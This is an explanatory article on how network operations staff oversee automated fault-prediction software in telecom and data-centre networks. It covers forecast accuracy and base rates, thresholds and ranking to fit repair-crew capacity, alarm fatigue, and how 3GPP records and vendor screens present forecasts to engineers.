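# Operator oversight of automated fault prediction in telecommunications and computer networks

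## How network faults are predicted and how forecasts reach operators

Telephone companies, internet providers and the owners of large data centres use software that forecasts which parts of their networks are about to fail. Some of this software also recommends repairs, and some carries them out. Operator oversight means that people read the forecasts, decide what to do about them, and can refuse or undo what the software does. Many of these people work in a network operations centre (NOC), where a team monitors a network and responds to its faults.

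### From alarm to closed ticket

Network equipment continuously reports measurements and event records, called telemetry. When a signal disappears or a value crosses a limit, the equipment raises an alarm, a notice that something is wrong now. Telecom Infra Project's *Network as a Service (NaaS) PlayBook*, a guide for network companies that serve mobile operators, gives watching for alarms as the first job of a network operations center (NOC).

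When a fibre is cut, equipment downstream stops receiving light and every affected board sends its own alarm, so a single break can fill a screen with alarms. In an example from *Toward Agentic Optical Networks* (2026), the alarm that matters is a loss of signal at one receiving port, and the other alarms further downstream are consequences of it.

Surveillance staff first group related alarms and set aside those explained by planned work. They then open a trouble ticket (the record used to track the fault until it is resolved), give it a priority and escalate it by a fixed procedure. Tier 1 engineers try to solve the problem remotely. Tier 2 engineers, who know a particular technology in depth, handle what tier 1 can't solve, and tier 3 is usually the equipment vendor.

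Diagnosis is the hard part of handling a fault. In *Large language models for optical network O&M*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how engineers compare the alarm pattern with known correlations, narrow the fault down to a stretch of fibre, a board or a module, and then check the idea against past readings such as received optical power. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) treats troubleshooting as a search on incomplete evidence, because signals are noisy, telemetry goes missing and a symptom can appear far from its cause. Old cases help, but *TeleDoCTR* (Trabelsi, 2026) lists searching past tickets among the tasks that make telecom troubleshooting slow, along with interpreting the new ticket and reading the documentation.

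A technician then repairs the fault, often based on information given over the phone. Li and colleagues warn that these spoken handovers lead to misunderstandings, which delay repairs and sometimes cause a second fault. After the repair, the NOC checks that the alarms have cleared and the measurements are back in their normal range, writes up the case and closes the ticket.

### Where a forecast comes in

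Fault management of this kind begins after something has broken. 3GPP's *TS 32.111-1* (2015), a specification from the partnership that writes mobile network standards, gives its purpose as detecting failures as soon as they occur and limiting their effects. A forecast is a statement that a named component or service is likely to fail within a stated period. It lets operators start earlier, sometimes when there are no alarms on the screen.

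A fault is a condition that can cause wrong behaviour, such as a laser that is losing power, and a failure is the resulting loss or degradation of service. *TelOps* (2024), a framework for running telecom networks, makes a similar distinction and adds risk, the probability that a failure will occur. Much of what the industry calls fault prediction is detecting a fault that already exists and forecasting the failure that may follow.

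An alarm is based on something a device has already measured, so an engineer can usually check whether it is spurious. A forecast can also be wrong, but there may be nothing to check when it arrives. The lead time, which is the interval between the forecast and the predicted failure, limits what operators can do. According to Li and colleagues, the usual response is a planned hardware replacement or some other preventive measure. Once a technician has replaced the part, the failure never happens, so operators don't get evidence that the forecast was right.

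### What the software predicts, and from what data

Optical signals degrade as lasers age and fibre deteriorates. *First Demonstration of Multi-Agent LLM System for Million-Scale Optical Link Management* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that addresses this problem in the data centres of the Chinese internet company Baidu, which contain several million optical transceivers, the modules that convert between electrical signals and light. The system collects readings from both ends of each link over 14 days, including the module's own diagnostics, the rate of bit errors before correction, and the signal-to-noise ratio. It also uses fault tickets and inspection reports for returned parts. Ordinary telecom operators often have much coarser data. Li and colleagues put the typical interval between readings at 15 minutes, whereas prediction would need detail down to the millisecond.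 Polling the devices more often can slow them down.

Radio links fail when signal quality falls too low to recover. *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks* (Papry, Spinnato and colleagues, 2026) used open data from the mobile operator Turkcell, covering 1,674 base stations in an urban deployment and 1,388 in a rural one. The useful telemetry was seconds with errors, seconds of unavailability, background bit errors, received power and link capacity. Earlier models had also used weather records, but these added almost nothing to the most accurate model. That model relied most on unavailability and background errors, which typically rose the day before a failure, so it was largely identifying links that were already having problems.

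To predict failures in hardware such as boards, base stations and whole network nodes, researchers have used equipment state data, performance indicators and alarm history. *A Non-intrusive Failure Prediction Mechanism for Deployed Optical Networks* (2021) relied on log files, because operators often want to predict failures in equipment that was not designed to support prediction. Even recent systems cover only some types of failure. The system at Baidu handles most port failures but not failed fans, failed power supplies or device crashes.

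Subscriber lines are one of the best-documented cases of fault prediction. Hu, Zhou and Yang (2024), in *Improving the Reliability of Cable Broadband Networks via Proactive Network Maintenance*, built a system named CableMon using eight months of 2019 data from a US cable provider, covering about 60,000 customer accounts. Every four hours the provider recorded each modem's signal-to-noise ratio, transmitted and received power, timeouts, and counts of corrected and uncorrectable errors. Under an industry guideline, more than 24% of the modems in one market would have needed immediate repair on any sampled day, which is more than any provider has the technicians to handle. Providers also need to know where a fault is, because faults in the shared network and faults in a customer's home need different crews, and sending the wrong one wastes the visit.

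### What comes out of a model

A classifier gives a number between 0 and 1. In the work of Papry and colleagues, this number is the estimated probability that a given radio link will fail within the next 24 hours. The estimates are calibrated if about eight in ten links scored 0.8 do fail in that time, which is not guaranteed.

An anomaly detector measures how unusual the current data look. One common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and rebuild them. An autoencoder trained on normal data rebuilds abnormal data badly, so the size of the error serves as the anomaly score. *A Generalized Transformer-based Radio Link Failure Prediction Framework in 5G RANs* (2024) describes an earlier system that predicted link failures this way. A high score gives operators a reason to investigate, but on its own it doesn't show how likely a failure is or when it would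 happen.

Time-to-failure models estimate when a component will fail, usually by predicting its remaining useful life. *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM Approach for Laser Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2022) defines this as the time a component can still perform its function before failing, and estimates it from a laser's output power over time. The three kinds of model can also work in sequence. *A Machine Learning-based Framework for Predictive Maintenance of Semiconductor Laser* (2022) first forecasts the laser's degradation, then runs an anomaly detector on the forecast values, and estimates remaining life only if the detector finds something abnormal. *A Review of Machine Learning-based Failure Management in Optical Networks* (2022) cites a model that cut the error in predicted laser lifetime from between 3.8 and 17 years to 1.12 years. An error of that size is small enough for budgeting spare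 parts but too large for planning a week's work or a single shift.

None of these raw scores is yet something an operator can use. Hossain and Aljoby (2026), in *MILD*, spell out the missing step. Their model produces a risk score *p* every minute for each service, and the software smooths it so that one bad minute does not set off an alert:

*s*(now) = α × *p*(now) + (1 − α) × *s*(a minute ago)

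The weight α is 2/(*W* + 1), where *W* controls how much earlier values count in the average. An alert goes out when *s* reaches a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold to aim for at most one false alert a day, but in testing the average was 3.9, with wide variation. They also ran several models with different horizons side by side. If the two-hour model raises an alert and the one-hour model does not, the failure should be between one and two hours away. All of this work used synthetic data, so the method is more informative than the scores.

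At Baidu, fixed rules first screen the readings, and a prediction model ranks the remaining links by risk. The software turns the riskiest into structured cases. Agents built on a large language model then add a diagnosis and a suggested fix, and engineers review critical operations.

Lead times range from seconds to days. *Measurement-Driven Early Warning for Resilient 5G NSA Railway Networks* (2025) tests warnings that come seconds ahead on a commercial metro network. Hossain and Aljoby report average lead times of 89 to 111 minutes, and the Turkcell models forecast one day ahead. Hu and colleagues' figures for the cable network imply a median of roughly 400 hours between the start of a detected fault and the customer's complaint. With a day or more of warning, a NOC can order a part and wait for a night-time maintenance window. A few seconds is too short even to open a ticket, so any response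 has to be automatic, under rules that somebody approved beforehand.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how often a forecaster is right. Precision is the share of its forecasts that are right, so false alarms lower it, while recall is the share of failures that it forecast, so missed failures lower it.

precision = correct forecasts / all forecasts

recall = correct forecasts / all failures

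Low precision means technicians are sent to healthy equipment, while low recall means customers lose service without the NOC being warned. Accuracy is nearly useless as a measure here because failures are so rare. In the Turkcell data, failures make up 0.3% of the rural samples and 0.06% of the urban ones, so a program that never predicted a failure would be 99.94% accurate on the urban data. One of the models that Papry and colleagues tested had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.92 on the rural data.

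Many papers combine precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which does not show whether a system's errors are mostly missed faults or false alarms. Su and colleagues report an F1 of 97.7% for their own system over ten weeks of live operation, and a fall of more than 60% in fault events. They do not give precision and recall separately, or explain how they counted a link that engineers repaired before it could fail.

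The cable study shows why precision and recall should be judged separately. Of the anomalies that CableMon detected, 81.9% led to a customer's trouble ticket, against 10.0% for the provider's existing tool. Yet both caught about the same share of network-related tickets, 23.0% for CableMon and 25.3% for the older tool. A manager looking only at recall would have kept the older tool, even though nine in ten of its detections led to no ticket. Some of those detections were probably real faults that nobody reported. Hu and colleagues used tickets as a stand-in because they had no independent record of which faults were real, and customers often don't report problems. *TelApart* (2024), another study of cable faults, found that in more than 90% of the faults in the shared network, 90% of the affected customers never called.

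### The management loop and the people in it

3GPP's *MDA in management loop*, part of its specification for analytics software, divides network management into a repeating cycle of observation, analytics, decision and execution. The analytics step produces forecasts and may also give likely causes and recommended actions. Nokia's *pCR 28.867 Rapporteur cleanup* (2024), a draft for a later 3GPP study, lists the questions this step should answer: what has happened or is likely to happen, where, when and why. According to 3GPP's *Concepts and overview*, the output can go to a person or directly to another program.

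A person can take part at any of the four steps. For a fault forecast, that might look like this:

| Step | What happens | What a person can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Software collects events, status and performance data | Add what a technician finds on site |
| Analytics | Software produces forecasts, causes and recommendations | Check the forecast against other evidence |
| Decision | A person or a program chooses the action and its timing | Approve, change, postpone or refuse |
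| Execution | The action changes the network, and the system records it | Do the work by hand, or stop or reverse it |

3GPP's *Management and orchestration; Management services for communication service assurance; Requirements* (2022) distinguishes two ways of running the cycle. In an open loop, the system collects, analyses and presents the data, and a human operator decides which action to take. In a closed loop, the system runs the whole cycle itself, while people outside the loop set its goals and limits and can follow its status. (In control engineering, "open loop" means that the controller gets no feedback.) 3GPP also counts a loop as open when some "other management entity" intervenes. That entity could be another piece of software, so an open loop may run without a person reviewing anything.

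3GPP notes that the time to complete an open loop depends on whether someone is available and how quickly they react. An open loop can therefore prevent a failure only if the lead time is longer than the time someone needs to notice the forecast, decide and finish the work. A closed loop removes the wait, but it can meet a situation that it cannot correct within its limits. The same specification then requires it to inform the operator or another management system, which may turn it back into an open loop. This handover is likely to happen when the network is already behaving strangely.

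Most real deployments will use closed loops for some actions and open loops for others, depending on the authority level, the strongest action the system may take without a new human decision. Wherever an operator sets that level, somebody has to judge whether to believe the forecast by weighing it against the telemetry, the component's history and the system's past record. Deciding whether to act is a separate step. An engineer may fully believe that a link will fail and still leave it alone until the weekend because a backup path exists, or may doubt the forecast and order a test anyway because the test takes little effort. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* recommends running at least one test that could prove the diagnosis wrong before making any change that might affect a large part of the network.

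The remaining decision is whether to let the system act on its own. Because no one approves each action in a closed loop, someone has to decide in advance for a whole class of forecasts and actions, relying mainly on the system's record so far.

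## Setting how many forecasts operators see

A forecasting system can score every port in a network every day, so somebody has to decide how many of those scores engineers see as forecasts. If the system shows too few, the NOC gets no warning of some failures, but if it shows too many, crews visit healthy equipment and staff may stop taking the forecasts seriously.

### Why most forecasts are false

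Take an operator with 50,000 ports, of which 50 fail in an ordinary week. Its model scores each port once a week and has a recall of 80%, so it forecasts 40 of the failures and misses 10. The false forecasts come from the other 49,950 ports. The false-positive rate is the share of these healthy ports that the model flags anyway. A rate of 1% sounds low, but it produces about 500 false forecasts:

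precision = 40 / (40 + 500) ≈ 7%

With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there are about 50 false forecasts and precision rises to 44%. The forecasts are still wrong more often than right. The general formula uses the base rate *b*, the share of ports that fail in the period (here 0.1%), and the false-positive rate *f*:

precision = recall × *b* / (recall × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

For half the forecasts to be right, *f* has to be about equal to recall × *b*, which is 0.08% in this example. AVSystem (2021), a software vendor, made a similar calculation for a provider with 1.2 million lines and 500 trouble tickets a day. The model would have to leave 99.96% of the healthy lines unflagged to produce no more false forecasts than true ones. Customers may also report a problem within hours of its start, so the model would have to run several times a day, and each run could flag more healthy lines.

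Because precision depends on how common failures are, a precision figure from one network may not hold in another. Papry and colleagues' results on rural radio links imply a false-positive rate of about 0.04%. A model with the same recall and false-positive rate on the urban links, where failures were a fifth as common, would have a precision of about 59% instead of 88%.

In the port example, an operator usually can't raise precision from 7% to 44% just by raising the model's threshold, because a higher threshold removes some true forecasts along with the false ones, and recall falls below 80%. Cutting false forecasts tenfold at the same recall requires a better model or better data.

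### The cost in hours and visits

Suppose an engineer needs 15 minutes to review a forecast and a technician needs three hours for a site visit, including travel. These times are invented, and an operator would put in its own. If the review screens nothing out, the week looks like this:

| | 1% false-positive rate | 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| True forecasts | 40 | 40 |
| False forecasts | about 500 | about 50 |
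| Review time | 135 hours | 22.5 hours |
| Site visits | 540 | 90 |
| Technician time | 1,620 hours | 270 hours |
| Visits per failure found | 13.5 | 2.25 |

A desk with one operator on duty around the clock provides 168 staff hours a week. At the 1% rate, reviewing forecasts would take up 80% of that time, leaving 20% for everything else, including live alarms. The visits would need about 40 full-time technicians, compared with about seven at the 0.1% rate.

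Review helps if engineers can reject false forecasts with little effort. If they could reject four in five of the false ones from their desks without losing any true ones, the 540 visits would fall to 140. That is optimistic for forecasts made long before a failure, because the equipment may not yet show anything an engineer can check.

### Fixed thresholds

The simplest rule is to show operators every forecast above a set score. Staff can learn what the score means, and equally risky ports are treated the same way every week. But the number of forecasts can change sharply if a heatwave or a software update shifts readings across the network. A threshold can also let through more false alerts than intended, as Hossain and Aljoby's did.

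A threshold set without regard to the size of the workforce can produce more repair jobs than crews can handle. CableLabs, the cable industry's research laboratory, issued a guideline that called for immediate repair whenever one measure of signal distortion fell below 18 decibels. In one market, following it would have sent crews to about a quarter of the modems.

*CableMon* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) instead learned its thresholds from customers' complaints. The researchers kept only the complaints that suggested a network problem, then looked for ranges of readings in which customers called more often. Single readings were noisy, so they also used measures of change over time, such as moving averages and variance. They trained the system on five months of data and tested it on the following three.

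Hu and colleagues designed CableMon for high precision and only moderate recall, because providers have a limited number of technicians. Their partner provider had also told them that even a 10% cut in customer calls would lower its costs significantly. In the test, 81.9% of CableMon's detections led to a customer's ticket, compared with 23.5% for a tool made by the cable company Comcast. The Comcast tool caught less than 3% of network-related tickets. CableMon also missed more than three-quarters of them, so a provider using it would still have needed most of its ordinary repair service.

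The tickets that CableMon predicted stayed open 32.5 hours longer on average than those the other tools predicted, which suggests that more of them needed real repair work. But the median time between the start of a detected fault and the customer's ticket was 164.1 hours shorter. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the faults were more urgent, but the shorter gap also gave the provider less time to fix them. These results come from historical data, and the researchers were still working towards deployment in 2020.

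### Ranking to fit the repair crew

In a second approach, the software sorts the forecasts by probability and shows only as many as the repair crew can handle. Suppose the operator in the port example has 200 spare technician hours a week, enough for 66 visits. At the 0.1% false-positive rate it has 90 forecasts, so 24 go without a visit. If the crew picked 66 at random, it would find about 29 of the 40 forecast failures, and with a useful ranking it would find more.

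*NEVERMIND, the Problem Is Already Fixed* (Jin, Duffield and colleagues, 2010) describes the best-documented early case, a system for predicting problems on DSL lines, which carry internet service over telephone wires. The study used 2009 data from an unnamed major US provider with millions of lines. Every Saturday the provider ran a short test on each line and recorded 25 measures, including speed, noise and signal loss. The model estimated the probability that the customer would report a problem within the next four weeks.

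The provider could handle 20,000 predicted problems a week with the capacity left after customer-requested repairs. Customer tickets peaked on Mondays and were lowest at weekends, so crews had the most spare time just after the Saturday test.

Jin and colleagues also used the cut-off to choose the model's inputs, based on how well each one helped rank real problems in the top 20,000. Common alternatives select inputs by how well they rank all lines, most of which no technician would visit. The capacity-based method found more real problems than any alternative within the first 20,000 forecasts, but one of the standard methods did better much further down the list. A provider that greatly increases its repair capacity may therefore need to retrain its model as well as show more of the list.

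About 40% of the top 20,000 lines had a customer ticket within four weeks, which meant about 8,000 correct forecasts and 12,000 apparently wrong ones each week. Jin and colleagues argue that many of the 12,000 were real problems that never became tickets. During an outage, for instance, a recorded message answers callers from the affected area, and no agent opens a ticket. An outage hit the same local equipment within a week for 12.7% of the apparently wrong forecasts, and within four weeks for 31.5%. These figures overstate the support for the argument, since a longer window catches more outages whether or not they were related to the line.

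Some customers behind the wrong forecasts may also have been away. The researchers had traffic records for 108 of these customers, and 18 had used no data from a week before the forecast to a week after it. An empty house would explain this, but so would a dead line. The 40% comes from a test on past data, since the deployment trial was still to come when the paper was written.

Even a very short list can contain many false forecasts. SCTE (2021), the cable engineers' society, published conference slides on a model with 41% precision at 5% recall, where about 3% of cases were positive. In 100,000 such cases, the model would find 150 of the 3,000 problems and produce about 216 false forecasts.

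A ranked list keeps the workload steady, but the level of risk at the cut-off changes from week to week. In a quiet week, the list has room for ports that are probably healthy, and the crew visits them anyway. In a bad week, the crew leaves out ports that it would normally repair. Managers who see only a steady workload may not notice that the network has become less reliable. Showing the probability of the last forecast on the list, and the number of forecasts just below it, would make the change visible.

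### Weighing a missed failure against a needless visit

Neither of these methods considers what a failure would cost. Let *p* be the probability of failure, *F* the full cost of the failure, *L* the part of that cost that early action would avoid, and *C* the cost of acting. The expected costs are:

waiting: *p* × *F*

acting: *C* + *p* × (*F* − *L*)

The operator should act when *p* × *L* > *C*, where *p* is the probability of a fault, *L* is the avoidable loss and *C* is the cost of acting. The break-even probability is *C*/*L*.

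Suppose a visit costs $300 and avoids $1,500 in losses if the forecast is correct. The visit breaks even when the probability of failure is 20%. A false alarm wastes $300, and a missed failure costs $1,200 more than a timely visit would have, so a miss is four times as expensive. In the port example, the visits lose money at the 1% false-positive rate, where 540 visits cost $162,000 and avoid $60,000 in losses. They save money at the 0.1% rate, where 90 visits cost $27,000 and avoid the same $60,000.

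The break-even test applies to each forecast separately. A list with an average precision of 44% can still include many ports with a 5% chance of failing, and visiting those would lose money. The test works only if the probabilities are calibrated.

Avoidable loss varies far more between ports than the cost of a visit does. If early repair of a hospital's port would avoid $30,000 of losses, a 1% chance of failure justifies a visit. A port with a working backup path may not justify one at any probability. The avoidable loss also shrinks when the lead time is short, because a technician who arrives after the failure prevents very little of it. The cost of action should include the risk that the repair itself interrupts service.

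An operator can use both costs and crew capacity to choose which forecasts to act on. It calculates the expected gain from each visit, *p* × *L* − *C*, drops the forecasts with negative results, and starts with the largest until the crew has no time left. If visits differ in length, it should rank them by expected gain per hour. Visiting a port with an 80% chance of failing and an avoidable loss of $400 has an expected gain of only $20. For the hospital port, with a 10% chance of failing, the expected gain is $2,700, yet a list sorted by probability alone would put it lower.

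The prices are hard to agree on because customers' lost time and damaged trust, unlike contract penalties, are not easy to count. A rule based only on cost will also tend to leave remote customers until last, since each visit takes longer and fewer people depend on each line. To avoid this, an operator has to limit how long a likely fault can wait.

### How people respond to frequent false alarms

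All of these calculations assume that staff handle the hundredth forecast as carefully as the first. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tested that assumption outside telecommunications. They distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm appears, from reliance, or continuing other work when there is no alarm. In principle, false alarms should weaken compliance, and missed events reliance.

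In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had students do a tracking task while monitoring a simulated system for faults, with an automated aid to warn them. The aid's errors were mostly false alarms for some students and mostly misses for others. False alarms hurt overall performance more than misses did. They weakened both compliance (acting on the aid's warnings) and reliance (trusting the aid when it gave no warning), while misses appeared to weaken only reliance. If the same pattern held in a NOC, staff who saw many false forecasts would act on forecasts more slowly and spend more time checking equipment that the system had not flagged.

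Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, combined results from 20 studies of imperfect aids. When an aid's reliability fell below about 70%, people tended to do worse than with no aid. Reliability in such experiments usually counts cases where the aid correctly raises no alarm as well as correct alarms, so the 70% figure is not a suitable target for precision. By that measure, the model with 7% precision is about 99% reliable, because it correctly raises no alarm for most of the 50,000 ports.

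In these experiments, faults occur often enough to study within a session, and participants must respond at once while doing another task. A NOC engineer may have hours to decide, can ask a colleague, and may be required by procedure to respond to every ticket. The engineer also works with the same system for years and may never learn whether a forecast was right. The general finding that false alarms make people less willing to act probably still applies, since an engineer who dismissed every forecast from the 1% example would be right 93% of the time. The size of the effect and the 70% figure may not carry over.

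Alarm overload can occur even when most forecasts are right, if more notices arrive than staff have time to review. Unless the system provides a way to choose among them, staff will probably use their own, such as taking the newest first or skipping sites that have caused trouble before. Human error is still possible with a shorter list, because staff who see only a few, mostly correct forecasts may start accepting them without enough checking, which is known as automation bias.

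### Grouping, suppressing and delaying forecasts

An operator can also reduce the number of notices without changing the model's threshold by grouping forecasts that probably share a cause. Jin and colleagues found that local equipment with more predicted line problems was more likely to have an outage in the following weeks. They suggested grouping the forecasts by the unit that connects a neighbourhood's lines, so that one truck could deal with most of the problems there. Grouping can also reveal a larger fault that no single line would show.

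Grouping forecasts can hide a line that has a different fault from the rest. If a technician repairs the shared equipment and closes the whole group, that line stays broken. Grouping can also make weak evidence look strong, because twenty forecasts that depend on one faulty sensor are only one piece of evidence. Engineers need to be able to open a group, see its most urgent forecast and close the forecasts one by one.

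Suppression hides forecasts that match a rule, such as those for equipment under planned maintenance or repeats of a forecast that someone has already reviewed. It works well for exact duplicates. A maintenance rule can hide a fault caused by the work itself, especially if nobody switches the rule off afterwards. Hiding forecasts for ports that have produced several false ones is also risky, because nobody finds out when the forecasts become correct. An expiry date on every rule limits how long it can hide real faults, and checking a small random sample of the hidden forecasts shows roughly how often this happens.

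Giving some forecasts low priority can have the same effect. Jin and colleagues proposed repairing lines with more customer activity first, since an absent customer won't notice a fault. But people also use a bad connection less, so this rule could push some of the worst lines to the bottom of the list.

Delay means waiting to see whether a warning persists. Suppose a model flags a failing port in 90% of readings and a healthy one in 1%. If the system requires two flags in a row and errors are independent, it flags only 0.01% of healthy ports and still catches 81% of failing ones. The reduction in false forecasts will usually be smaller, because real errors are rarely independent. A port with an unusual but harmless reading will often have another the next time.

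Waiting for more evidence also uses up lead time, so more faults may reach customers before crews can fix them. CableMon's data arrived every four hours, so waiting for two more readings would use eight of the roughly 400 hours of warning it typically gave. With readings every 15 minutes, the same rule would take half an hour, about a third of the lead time that Hossain and Aljoby reported. In the DSL study, about 80% of the predicted tickets arrived within two weeks, and some arrived almost immediately. Jin and colleagues calculated that if crews fixed every predicted problem by the Monday after the Saturday test, up to 15% of the customers who were going to complain would already have done so. With three days for the repairs, the figure rose to 20%.

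## Designing the forecast display

Limiting the number of forecasts gives engineers time to read each one, but they can act on a forecast only if it contains the right information. A line such as "Link 4417: 0.87" leaves out what will fail, when, and who will notice, and gives engineers nothing to check.

### What a forecast has to tell an operator

Nine items cover most of what an engineer needs. The example below is an invented forecast for an optical link.

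| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Component | Port 4 on card 2, Northfield exchange |
| Expected failure | Complete loss of signal |
| Time window | 09:00 Wednesday to 09:00 Friday |
| Probability | 60% within the window |
| Service impact | 1,200 broadband customers, backup path working |
| Evidence | Reflected light has increased for three days |
| Possible causes | Dirty connector 75%, damaged connector 15%, unknown 10% |
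| Recommendation | Inspect and clean the connector |
| Data age | Last reading 10 minutes ago |

The forecast has to identify the component specifically enough for a technician to find it. Otherwise, the technician may visit the right building but test the wrong port. The probability means little without a time window. A 60% chance of failure within two days probably calls for a visit, whereas a 60% chance within ten years is normal for a lot of equipment.

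Service impact depends on things the model may have no data about, such as whether the backup path is working. The display should check the path's status when an engineer opens the forecast, because the path may have failed since the software made the forecast. The possible causes determine who goes to the site and which spare parts they take.

The age of the data behind a forecast is easy to overlook. With readings every four hours, as in the cable study, a forecast made a minute ago could rest on data that were almost four hours old. If a device stops reporting, its last forecast can stay on the screen and look current. A display that shows the time of the last reading, and marks the forecast when the next reading is overdue, deals with both problems.

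A list can't show all nine items for every forecast. An engineer can choose which forecast to open from the component, expected failure, time window, probability and impact. The other four items can appear once the forecast is open.

### The standard 3GPP record

3GPP has standardised the output of failure prediction for 5G networks in a specification called TS 28.104. The European standards body ETSI republishes it, and ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Management Data Analytics (MDA)* (2025) is version 19.3.0, from October 2025. Its fields match the nine items only in part:

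| What the operator needs | Nearest field in TS 28.104 | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Component | `failurePredictionObject` | Mandatory |
| Expected failure | `potentialFailureType` | Mandatory |
| Time window | `eventTime`, `analyticsWindow` | Mandatory |
| Probability | `confidenceDegree` | Optional |
| Service impact | None (`perceivedSeverity` gives urgency) | Mandatory |
| Evidence | `statisticsInfoList` | Optional |
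| Possible causes | `potentialFailureCause` | Optional |
| Recommendation | `recommendedActions` | Optional |
| Data age | `analyticsOutputGenerationTime` | Mandatory |

The failure-prediction output has two other mandatory fields. `issueID` identifies the forecast, and `managementDataCollectionRecommendations` lists data that someone could collect to help diagnose the predicted failure.

The most serious weakness of the ETSI specification is that software can comply with it without giving a probability. ETSI defines `confidenceDegree` as a probability range but stores it as a single number. That number also covers a whole list of results, so an engineer can't tell whether 0.8 refers to the failure, its timing or its cause.

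The timing fields are also ambiguous. `eventTime` holds a single moment, which suggests more precision than most models have. `analyticsWindow` has a start and an end, so it could hold a period such as two to four days. But the definition doesn't specify whether this is the period when the failure is likely or the period the analysis covers.

`perceivedSeverity` uses the severity scale from X.733, the International Telecommunication Union's alarm standard. That standard reserves the level "warning" for potential or impending faults, so on a strict reading every forecast would be a warning, however much damage the failure would do. The 3GPP list also has "intermediate" in place of X.733's "indeterminate", which means the severity is unknown. A developer who took the 3GPP word literally would place unknown cases in the middle of the scale.

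`potentialFailureCause` holds only one cause, so software that finds two possible causes must drop one or put it in a vendor extension, which the specification allows. `analyticsOutputGenerationTime` records when the software produced the forecast, but the readings used to make it could be much older. The component field covers radio cells and mobile network functions, so an operator forecasting faults in optical ports or cable modems would need another format.

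The receiving system may request only some of the output, so a blank cause field might mean that the model found no cause, that the software doesn't support the field, or that the request didn't include it. Engineers will draw different conclusions from each, so the display should distinguish them.

### Proposals to change the record

In August 2024 the equipment maker Nokia proposed adding a predicted root cause, a trend and a recovery time to the failure prediction output in Release 19, the set of 3GPP specifications then in preparation. Nokia's *Rel-19 pCR Evaluation and conclusion of enhancement of failure prediction analytics* (2024) argued that the existing output gave users only a basic understanding of a failure's effect. The trend would show whether the predicted failure was becoming more severe, less severe or neither. The software would estimate the recovery time from the predicted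 cause and past cases.

Seeing how a forecast's severity has changed and how long the failure is expected to last would help an engineer set priorities. Two forecasts can have the same severity today although one has been getting worse all week, and a failure that clears in two minutes may not justify a night-time visit. Nokia also wanted it to be easier to match a forecast with the alarm that followed, which an operator must do to check whether its forecasts are right.

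In November Nokia submitted a formal change request, *Rel-19 CR TS 28.104 Enhancing the failure prediction use case* (2024), to extend the failure-prediction output. 3GPP's *New Usecase on Management data collection recommendation for predicted failure*, draft text for a study, also recommended extending it. Version 19.3.0 still has no field for trend or recovery time in that output. It does have a field for the cause, which covers part of what Nokia wanted, and fields for data-collection recommendations and threshold statistics, two other subjects of the draft text.

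If the forecasts lack a trend field, an operator can still build a simple trend by storing successive forecasts for the same component and plotting how their severity and probability change. Recovery time is harder to estimate because it requires records of how long similar repairs took.

Nokia's *Removing recommendations options* (2022) proposed deleting recommendations from Release 17 because each use case modelled them differently, with no common format for details such as duration, confidence and significance. Nokia also asked how a system should handle conflicting recommendations, and wanted more time to work out a model that companies could implement.

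Release 19 nevertheless includes recommendations. 3GPP's *Management and orchestration; Management Data Analytics (MDA)* (2025), an earlier edition of the same specification, has a shared data type called `RecommendedAction`, and version 19.3.0 uses it in the failure-prediction output. The receiving system can also exclude equipment it isn't allowed to change. ETSI explains that making only some of the recommended changes could unbalance the network or make it oscillate.

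The shared type doesn't solve the whole display problem, because a forecast may include any number of recommended actions and the specification treats them as an unordered set. An engineer who receives "restart the card" and "clean the connector" needs to know which to try first, and whether doing one makes the other unnecessary.

### Ciena's screens

Ciena, a US maker of optical network equipment, has patented screens that show many of these items to NOC staff. Ong, Côté and colleagues (2024) describe each screen in *Systems and Methods for Safeguarding Artificial Intelligence-Based Network Control*. They state that the software improves usability and acceptance among operators, but this is a claim about a design, not a measurement of how the screens perform in use.

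The opening screen has a map of the network, a summary of equipment at risk and a graph of how that risk has changed. Clicking through to the operator view brings up a single list of ongoing and predicted issues:

| Issue | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Optical line failure | Ongoing | 10 |
| Loss of signal | Predicted | 7.5 |
| Remote fault | Predicted | 4.0 |

Each row can also show a ticket number, a time and a description. Ong and colleagues argue that AI software should fit the way a NOC already works, because operators are unlikely to change their staff and procedures to suit the software. A single list helps with this, since engineers don't have to remember to check a separate screen for forecasts.

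The drawback is that the list puts ongoing and predicted issues on one scale. The severity score combines an issue's urgency (including whether it is ongoing or only forecast), its effect on service and its alarm level, but the patent gives no formula. An engineer can't tell whether the loss of signal scores 7.5 because it would be a moderate failure or because it would be a very serious one that hasn't happened yet. Showing the three parts beside the total would settle this, as would a filter that separates ongoing issues from predicted ones when the NOC is busy.

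Selecting the predicted loss of signal opens a chart of past readings and forecast values. The chart shows that optical return loss, which compares the light sent into a fibre with the light reflected back, has fallen over three days. A fall means more light is being reflected, often by a poor connection. The software gives a "high probability" that the link will lose its signal in the next two to four days.

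The next screen lists two possible causes, dirty connectors at 90% and a circuit pack mismatch at 10% (a circuit pack is a plug-in equipment card). Each has its own repair steps. For dirty connectors, the engineer checks the transmitted power and cleans the connectors, then restarts or corrects the circuit packs only if that fails. This order makes sense because cleaning takes little effort and addresses the more likely cause.

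For the predicted remote fault, the screen recommends that the engineer contact the client, because the errors come from the client's circuit, which is outside the operator's network. The display therefore needs to support recommendations other than sending a repair crew.

### Four numbers that look alike

The loss-of-signal screens involve four quantities that an engineer could easily confuse:

| Quantity | What it measures | In Ciena's example |
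|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | How likely the link is to lose its signal in the window | "High", with no figure |
| Confidence in the cause | How likely dirty connectors are to be the reason | 90% |
| Severity | How urgent and damaging the issue is | 7.5 |
| Predictability of the issue type | How well the software can forecast this kind of issue | No separate figure |

The only percentages in the example belong to the causes. An engineer who sees 90% beside a predicted loss of signal may well take it for the chance of failure. If the chance of failure were actually 60%, and dirty connectors caused 90% of such failures, the chance of losing the signal because of dirty connectors would be:

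0.60 × 0.90 = 54%

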